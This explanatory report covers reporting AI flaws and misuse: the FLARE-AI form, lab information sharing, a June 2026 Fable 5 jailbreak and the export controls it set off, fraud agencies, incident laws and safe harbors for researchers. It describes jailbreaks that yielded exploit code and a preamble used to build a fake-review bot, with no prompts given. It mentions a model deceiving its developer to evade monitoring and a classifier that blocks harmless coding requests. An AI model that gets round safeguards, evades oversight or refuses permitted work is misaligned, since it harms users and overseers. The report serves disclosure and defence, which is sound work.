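Form length is another problem. OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a project that studies attacks on AI systems, has 53. A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one may leave out what an engineer needs. Among the experts, finders wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more detail. Recipients considered it critical to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked about this.

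The fourth problem the researchers identified is a lack of sharing. Eight systems coordinate, but that figure probably overstates how much they share, because three of the eight belong to labs and the researchers found little evidence that labs share reports with competitors. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

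### The proposals behind FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made the three proposals from which the system developed. The first was a standard flaw report, so that a finder could write one account for all recipients. According to Longpre and Appel, it would identify the AI system, the time, the policies broken and the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. It would also include tags to help recipients decide what to handle first.

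They also proposed flaw bounties, which would extend bug bounties to problems of safety and trustworthiness. Finders would submit reports through a system that let them stay anonymous while discussing the fix with the company. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes anonymous discussion difficult. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty only partly matches this proposal.

The third proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the organizations able to act on it, including labs, companies that host models, app developers and government agencies. For a sensitive flaw, it would also decide how long to wait before telling the public and consider requests for more time.

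FLARE-AI does part of the center's job by providing the standard report and a way to deliver it, but somebody still has to work out which companies a jailbreak affects and negotiate a publication date with them. CERT/CC already does this for software. Carnegie Mellon University says that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure, and that specialists will review the reports sent there.

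### Filling in the form for the fake-review case

The form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw has already caused harm. The analyst can answer yes, because the operator used the preamble to build a program that is deceiving shoppers. The second is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the answer is also yes. The third is about child sexual abuse material. The answer here is no, but a yes would block the report and direct the analyst to the proper authorities.

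The first two answers determine whether the case is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. If the analyst had found the preamble in a forum post and knew of nobody who had used it, the analyst would answer no to the first question, and the form would contain fewer questions about victims.

The analyst then names the assistant and its version, or selects "unknown" if the saved sessions don't make this clear. Contact details are optional. The form links to the policies of the company that makes the assistant, so the analyst can identify the rule the operator seems to have broken.

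The analyst would choose an economic harm and name shoppers and honest sellers as the people affected. The form has separate questions about how serious the harm is for individuals and for society. This separation suits fake reviews, since each buyer may lose only the price of a bad kettle while thousands of such purchases push honest sellers out of the market.

The analyst must answer only six questions but can fill in up to 30 fields, including one for session identifiers. They can also attach files, describe each one, and say whether and when they plan to publish.

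All this works for the preamble, but some of the form's questions make little sense for the review program. One is how to reproduce the problem, which the analyst shouldn't try to do. Another is what resources an attacker needs to exploit the flaw, which assumes that the AI system is the target. Here the operator used the assistant as an ordinary customer would, and the target was the marketplace. The marketplace needs the names of the fake accounts more than anything else in the report, but they would probably have to go in the description or an attachment.

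In the last step, the analyst downloads the report and chooses its recipients. FLARE-AI preselects some recipients based on the earlier answers. These may include public incident databases, because the analyst said harm had already occurred. The analyst should deselect those databases until the program is offline, since a public entry could warn the operator.

The possible recipients are AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. An ordinary web host or shopping site is none of these, so the two companies that could stop the program that day wouldn't receive the report. The analyst could send them the downloaded file, but a short email with the server's address or the account names would be easier for an abuse desk to use.

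### What the live service delivers

The website, ai-reports.org, opened as a demo on July 1, 2026. Zhu and colleagues explained that users could complete a report, download it and choose recipients, but that the site could deliver it only to a few organizations that had agreed to take part. For the others, the site listed where the report should go. The developers were still building the remaining connections.

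More organizations may have joined since then, but the analyst shouldn't assume that a company has the report just because they selected its name. It is safest to send the downloaded file to the lab as well and ask for an acknowledgment. The site also has a directory of 15 reporting systems that explains when to use each one. Until more organizations receive reports through the form, the directory may save finders more time.

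### Coordinators and record keepers

Most of the bodies in the table below collect reports so that other people can learn from them, rather than to solve the problem a finder reports. The table draws on the FLARE-AI survey and Carnegie Mellon's account of CERT/CC's role.

| Body | What it accepts | What it does with a report | Required fields / all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's products | Reviews it and, if warranted, arranges disclosure with the companies affected; can issue CVE numbers and public notes | 13 / 23–29 |
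| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems | Uses it to study attackers' methods and possible defenses | 15 / 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Adds it to a public record used to study trends | 7 / 19 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Adds it to a public catalog of failures and harms | 6 / 13–19 |
| OECD | Incidents and hazards | Tracks events across countries; some governments use its reporting framework internally | 7 / 29 |

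Only CERT/CC would contact the companies and try to get the preamble fixed, as it did for the two jailbreaks it published in April 2025. MITRE could use a report to help defenders recognize similar attacks, but that wouldn't necessarily lead the lab to change its model. The OECD's framework was not a public submission form when the researchers checked in July 2025, so the analyst may not be able to submit a report there.

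None of the five would take down the review program. The AI Incident Database could record it later, probably after a journalist had written about it. Its editors gather news coverage and combine articles about the same event into one entry, according to TIME. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told the magazine that journalists cover only some incidents and that the database doesn't receive all of those. He attributed part of the rise in recorded incidents to growing media interest. The database can therefore show that a type of fraud exists, but not how common it is.

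Such records can still give a lab or regulator reason to look for a common cause, for example if entries from several countries describe review bots built in much the same way. After the takedown, the analyst can add an entry without helping the operator escape.

### What labs tell one another

Labs could spare finders much of this work by forwarding the reports they receive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced the agreement on March 28, 2025.

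It covers weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, and threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their filters.

There is some evidence that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Three months later, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credited the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies. Neither publication gives figures or describes a jailbreak that one lab fixed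 after a warning from another. Members have good reasons to keep the details confidential, but someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI can't count on Google hearing about it.

The Forum deliberately limits the agreement to the most serious risks distinctive to advanced AI, so the review preamble would probably not qualify. The person running the review program doesn't fit the Forum's description of a threat either, because they are attacking a marketplace, not a model.

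Labs sometimes warn each other about customers, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan operator and Anthropic did with the dating-app studio, but each lab decided for itself whom to tell. Labs may be more willing to share warnings when the customer is harming them. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post about business risk, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share information about users who break the companies' terms by training copies of models on the originals' answers. If this second-hand account is right, the labs already have a way to exchange the kind of information that a misuse report contains.

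A report that reaches every lab may still get different treatment at each one. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. A shared severity scale might reduce the disputes over seriousness, though each lab would still decide when to make changes. The Forum has proposed such a scale, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), and its criteria resemble those in Anthropic's draft.

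For software bugs, the labs have accepted a more uniform process. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, through which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others will handle vulnerabilities in critical open-source software, with one response team and one standard disclosure process. These companies often use the same open-source libraries, so they all benefit from a fix, but a lab benefits less from helping a competitor ban a scammer.

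The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a plan closer to what the analyst needs. SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, and notify the organizations affected. It is modeled on a NASA system for confidential aviation safety reports. SAFE was still a draft in August 2026, and it seems designed mainly for companies reporting their own failures.

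Those companies would be taking a risk. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE gives no formal legal protection to a company that discloses damaging details. SAFE's backers expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams are used to exchanging information about threats. That habit may be enough to get companies to share details of an outside attack, but their lawyers are likely to be more cautious about disclosing the companies' own mistakes.

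### Where a shared form falls short

No lab has to connect to FLARE-AI, and one that does can still leave a report unread. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that setting up a way to receive incident reports doesn't provide the staff to deal with them. Smaller developers may also lack the resources to connect, even though a jailbreak that works on a large lab's model may work on theirs too.

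Making it easier to send one report to many organizations also increases the time wasted on bad reports. If 12 organizations each spend half an hour checking the same false report, they lose six hours in total. Security researchers who tried the prototype warned that many reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognizes reports with similar meanings. That software would suit jailbreak reports better than misuse reports, because a near-duplicate misuse report may contain new evidence.

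A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also be a security risk, because it would be valuable to criminals. FLARE-AI does not create one by default. The finder can produce a report without the service keeping a copy, then decide whether to send it. Each recipient would still hold a copy, and any of them could be breached. The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would be more exposed, because it could hardly manage deadlines without keeping the reports.

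There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI gets problems fixed sooner. In the trial sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. This revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the developers corrected. The sessions didn't test whether labs respond faster to these reports, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. Researchers could test this by sending comparable jailbreaks through FLARE-AI and through the labs' own channels, then measuring how long each lab took to reply and how far each jailbreak's success rate fell.

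Even with better delivery, sending misuse reports widely would still be a problem. Sending a dozen labs a report about a product flaw can help all of them, but a report about the review program is an accusation against a person, and it may be wrong. For instance, the account might belong to a customer whose access key someone stole. If the analyst sent that customer's details to a dozen organizations, most could do nothing useful with them, and the analyst would have no reliable way to withdraw the accusation later.

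The analyst can still avoid writing each message from scratch by working from one private record of the times, files, accounts and server address. They can submit the preamble separately through FLARE-AI, in a report that doesn't identify the operator.

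## When should the authorities be told, and what can follow?

The companies the analyst has written to can close accounts and take servers offline. Unlike them, governments can arrest the operator and force companies to hand over records. Officials can also take steps that the person who alerted them didn't expect. In June 2026, for example, a warning from Amazon ended with Anthropic withdrawing two of its models worldwide.

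Amazon warned about a jailbreak its researchers had found while testing a model, not about something harmful already in use. Someone who reports an ongoing scam is more likely to get too little attention than too much, because most official channels are overloaded or reserved for far larger disasters.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It said at launch that making any model immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

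Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) also reports that Anthropic heard first. Up to this point, Amazon had followed the usual routine for a software bug.

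On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other labs. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

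On Friday, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a government license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

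Export controls were not well suited to this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the order's legal basis plausible on its face but considers it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

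### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about much of what happened before the letter arrived. Besides the accounts above, the table draws on *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), and *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

| Question | Officials and people close to them | Anthropic and people close to it |
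|---|---|---|
| Did the government approve Fable 5's release? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | Anthropic had explicit approval; one source says only that the government did not object |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | A call at 1 p.m. on Friday gave it 90 minutes and no details |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
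| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Yes, according to one unnamed source | The White House never raised it with the company |

Reporters also disagree about the timing. The Irish Times dates Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday, while most accounts put it on Thursday. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the evening letter. The deadline seems more likely to have followed the 1 p.m. call, since that would explain why the letter arrived after the deadline had passed.

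It isn't clear that Amazon volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy raising the matter almost by accident, but Nolan also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

### How serious was the finding?

Officials had reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and it was relying on safeguards to make Fable 5 an exception. A bypass found within two days could have been the first of many. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report also reflect only what its researchers tried, and a determined attacker might have achieved more with the same technique.

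Officials had also begun to distrust the company. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials thought one of the additions, a South Korean phone company, might have links to China. Anthropic quickly ended a global telecommunications firm's access when the government asked, according to a source close to the company.

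We Got This Covered, citing Politico, reported that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. If so, the jailbreak was real, which Anthropic hadn't denied. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that Friday night, described the vulnerabilities as minor, already known and within reach of other public models.

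Anthropic later tested this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many less capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved, also said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

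The most detailed outside criticism came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. She said the company wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. In her view, the model had done what defenders need it to do every day, and Anthropic couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

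Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. By that Sunday evening, more than 40 people had signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't seen the report yet, so their letter is better evidence of what security professionals think of export controls than of what Amazon found.

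The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced. There is less evidence about how the company behaved, because the public accounts don't include Amazon's first message or Anthropic's reply. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic initially held that the issue wasn't real. If so, Anthropic may have handled the conversation badly even if it was right about the vulnerabilities.

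Anyone who reports a jailbreak to officials can make a similar dispute less likely by running the same test on an older or weaker model and including both results. The report should also make clear whether anyone is known to have used the jailbreak in an attack. Officials with only a day to decide are unlikely to establish either point themselves.

### The return of Fable 5, and what changed

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without an agreement. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Lutnick eased the controls on June 26, letting a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

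By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic expects any answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a different one.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that she had predicted this harm. Large companies may get access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but most organizations never will. A small hospital's programmer fixing a security bug may now get help from a less capable model, while an attacker can use a foreign or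 open-weight model.

Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government about them. It will give officials its new safeguards to test and show them its threat reports before publication. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter setting out Lutnick's terms, which include reporting malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. The dispute also led to the draft severity scale and the HackerOne program for Fable 5 jailbreaks.

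A report sent privately to Anthropic may now reach the US government. Anthropic hasn't defined "significant", and a fake-review bot probably wouldn't qualify. But a researcher outside the United States who reports a serious cyber jailbreak might reasonably ask which agencies will see the report and whether Anthropic will pass on the researcher's name.

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models, according to Nolan. A lab that expects a small finding to take its main product offline has a reason not to report it. Whether the new promises outweigh that incentive depends partly on how officials respond to the next minor jailbreak.

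### Police and fraud agencies

Jassy reached a cabinet secretary within a day, but the analyst will have to use a web form. For the fake-review program, a fraud agency is the best place to start. Fraud is a crime whether or not the operator had help from an AI model, so the analyst doesn't need to prove which assistant wrote the code.

In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports from victims and from people filing on someone else's behalf, with no minimum loss. It passes complaints to investigators instead of investigating them itself. The center received more than 850,000 complaints in 2024. A single report about fake reviews may get no reply, but an account name or payment address in it could match one in another complaint.

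The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a better place to report the reviews themselves. Since October 2024, a federal rule has let it seek fines from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews, including ones written by AI. Anyone can file a report. The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints, but it shares them with other law enforcement agencies. If the analyst can identify the seller who benefits from the reviews, that name belongs near the top of the report.

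People in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can use Report Fraud, the national service that replaced Action Fraud. Those in the EU should go to their national police, since Europol doesn't take crime reports from the public.

It is worth reporting to the police early because US investigators can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90. The analyst can only ask the host and the lab to keep their records. The analyst's report to the police should list the companies likely to hold evidence, with the server address, account names and session identifiers that would help each of them find it.

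Investigators may want the server to stay online for a while so they can trace the operator. Unless they ask for a delay, the analyst shouldn't hold back the reports to the host and the marketplace, because a fraud agency may take weeks to read the complaint and shoppers would keep losing money.

### National cyber agencies

Cyber agencies deal mainly with attacks on computer systems. If the analyst had found evidence of a break-in at a hospital or water utility, as Gambit did in Mexico, they should have told the agency in the victim's country the same day. Such an agency may be able to reach the victim's security staff faster than a stranger can, and may recognize the attacker's methods from other cases.

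CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a form for security incidents with 18 to 20 required fields and up to 45 in all, according to Longpre and colleagues. The form doesn't allow anonymous reports, although CERT/CC's vulnerability form does. Someone who finds stolen passwords and a record of a live attack should use CISA's form, or phone the agency if the attack is still under way.

The fake-review program doesn't break into anything, so a cyber agency is unlikely to take it on. But anyone can report a suspected phishing site to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can arrange for its removal. This gives whoever finds the site another option when the host's abuse desk is slow.

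### What the AI laws leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU AI Act both require companies to report serious incidents, but lawmakers wrote them for much larger harms than the harmful builds this report covers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit scoring | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
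| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| Can the public use this route? | Yes | No, but anyone can complain that a company has broken the Act | No |

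SB 53 is unusual in letting any member of the public report a "critical safety incident". The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A report must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
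- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

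Common fraud falls far below this threshold. If each cheated shopper lost $30, the review program would have to cheat more than 33 million people in a single incident to reach it. Even then, a person ran the program, so the state might decide that the model had acted with oversight. The Mexican breaches probably wouldn't qualify either. Claude did much of the hacking, but nobody has reported deaths or losses on that scale, and a human attacker directed the work.

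The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and has no minimum number of victims. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. But the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems depends on what the system is for, and ordinary coding assistance isn't on the list of high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a finder should check whether this duty has taken effect.

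The duty for general-purpose models is more likely to cover the assistant's maker. That company must track and report serious incidents, but it can only report those it knows about. A finder who sees serious harm can therefore help by telling the company explicitly that the case may be a reportable incident, and why. Small losses from misleading reviews are unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

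The finder can also complain to a market surveillance authority about a company that seems to have broken the Act, for example by failing to report. This isn't a way to get a scammer's server taken down. FLARE-AI won't prepare the complaint, because Longpre and colleagues designed it to coordinate reports, not to prepare submissions for regulators.

Neither law would have required a report of Amazon's jailbreak, because nobody had been harmed. The government's fastest and most forceful response to a jailbreak began with a phone call, outside any channel set up for such reports.

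### Child sexual abuse material

The earlier advice about saving evidence does not apply to sexual images of children. A finder should not copy them, take screenshots or attach them to a report, because possessing or sending them can itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues point out that this can be true even when the images are evidence of a flaw in an AI model.

A good motive is only a limited defense. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images. It allows a defense for someone who had fewer than three images, acted promptly and in good faith, showed them to nobody except law enforcement, and either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them and gave the police access. An analyst who copied a whole server could easily have three or more. English courts have treated downloading an image as "making" it, a more serious offense than possession.

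Sexual images of children can be illegal even if they don't show a real event. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and English law covers realistic "pseudo-photographs". A finder therefore shouldn't assume that AI-made images are safe to keep. They also shouldn't test whether a model will produce more, because repeating the prompt could create illegal material, even though it would strengthen a report about an ordinary jailbreak.

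The finder should stop looking through the files, write down where the material is and when it appeared, and contact the designated hotline. In the United States this is the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in Britain it is the Internet Watch Foundation. INHOPE, an international association of hotlines, can direct people in many other countries to the right one. If a child may be in immediate danger, the finder should call the police first.

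The hotline needs the web address or server location in words and will explain what to do next. The finder can also tell the lab or the host that such material exists and that the hotline has the details, without sending any of the material. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they know about it. Google's bug-reporting program sends researchers to a separate legal form for illegal content.

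If the analyst had already downloaded the files from the review operator's server and found such images among them, they should stop opening or sharing the copy and speak to a lawyer and the police straight away. They shouldn't forward the images to the hotline, the lab or a colleague for a second opinion. They should ask the lawyer before deleting anything, since the rules on destroying the files differ between countries and the police may need them.

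## What protects the person who reports?

Any organization the analyst has written to might ask how the analyst got the operator's files. Reading files that a server shows to everyone usually carries little legal risk, but using a password from those files to log in to an account could be a crime, even if the analyst only wants evidence for the police. AI labs have made some promises to people who test their models, but a lab can't give anyone permission to enter a computer it doesn't own.

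### Observers, testers, builders and employees

The risks depend mainly on what the person did before reporting.

| Person | Example in the fake-review case | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A shopper with screenshots, or the analyst reading the open server | A claim of unauthorized access or misuse of personal data; a defamation claim if the report names the wrong person |
| Tester | The analyst trying the preamble on the assistant, or a password on another server | Loss of the account or a lawsuit for testing the model; prosecution for entering the server |
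| Builder | The user who asked for the program and now regrets it | A ban, a lawsuit from the marketplace, prosecution |
| Lab employee | An investigator who thinks the lab ignored the case | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement |

So far the analyst is an observer, though US courts haven't fully settled whether reading an unprotected server can be a crime. In 2012, a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over the collection of about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T web server that required no password. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it didn't decide whether the collection was illegal. In 2022, another appeals court concluded that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against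 hacking.

The operator's server had no login either, but the operator presumably didn't mean to publish it. The analyst should keep a note that the server required no password, and stop at the first page that requires one.

### Lost accounts and legal threats

A tester can lose an account without breaking any law, because the terms of service are a contract that lets the lab close accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended people during public interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' identities, so outsiders can't check whether each suspension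 was unfair.

The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, did go public. He had helped show that the image generator Midjourney could produce what he and a co-author called visual plagiarism. Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he had created to finish the project, and didn't refund his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property rights.

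Suspensions have limited other research too. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiments because repeated failed attempts led to suspension. But the researchers reported no trouble when testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

Lawsuits against people who test AI models seem to be much rarer. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit and accused the newspaper of hacking because it had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. The accusation shows how a lab's lawyers might describe unwelcome testing, but it was made against a large company that had already sued, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would take legal action against an independent researcher.

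A suspended researcher can appeal, but the odds look poor. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700, or one in 30. Many of the other appeals may have come from people who deserved their bans, and the figures don't show how many came from researchers.

Publicity may help protect someone who reports. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, a well-known developer, for "suspicious activity". It restored the account within hours, after his post about the suspension had gained attention (Speak, 2026, *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude*). Steinberger wasn't reporting misuse, and Anthropic may have reversed the decision for other reasons. An analyst with few followers couldn't count on such a quick response.

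For a small security firm, the account at risk may be the one its staff use every day. The analyst would do better to send the preamble to the lab, whose staff can test it without breaking the terms and can also see how the assistant responded to the operator.

### A promise not to sue, and another not to suspend

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that labs protect researchers with two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor. Under their model wording, the lab would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who conducts good-faith research within its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, waive any terms of service that conflict with the research, and make no claim under the US law against breaking digital locks. If someone else sued the researcher, the lab would make known that the research was done in good faith.

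A lab could keep all those promises and still close the researcher's account. The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, is meant to prevent this. The lab would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeals process, and reinstate any researcher it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

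Longpre and colleagues didn't want the labs alone to decide who counts as a researcher. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to judge whether a person had acted in good faith. Under such a rule, the company whose product failed decides whether the person who exposed the failure deserves protection.

The paper suggests two ways to bring in outsiders. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and issue them access keys. The lab could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan already had a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. The other option is to review suspensions afterwards, preferably with an independent body involved.

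Advance approval suits a planned study better than an accidental discovery. The analyst didn't know about the preamble until the server turned up, and waiting weeks for a university's approval would delay the report. A quick appeal would be more useful to the analyst.

### What companies have adopted

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found it unclear which activities it covered. An analyst at a private firm might reasonably wonder whether "academic" covers their work.

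In June 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the proposal to US policymakers. It pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but hadn't done the same for AI safety research. Eight months later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. The 2025 proposals for flaw bounties that led to FLARE-AI also called for legal safe harbors, so that people don't risk a lawsuit by using a reporting program.

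Labs have since opened more programs that invite particular tests, such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's program for Fable 5 jailbreaks. Someone who follows a program's rules has a good argument that the company authorized the work. The invitation-only programs offer clearer permission but require a non-disclosure agreement. None of these programs clearly covers the analyst's preamble.

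A standard promise of legal protection could fill some of the gaps. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which hosts bug bounties for other companies, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that sets out authorization and legal protections for people testing AI systems. It accompanies an older statement for ordinary security research. CyberScoop reported that the new one covers unintended behaviors and outputs, and that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, wanted it to build on security researchers' existing protections. A jailbreak seems to fit that description better than it fits a traditional bug bounty.

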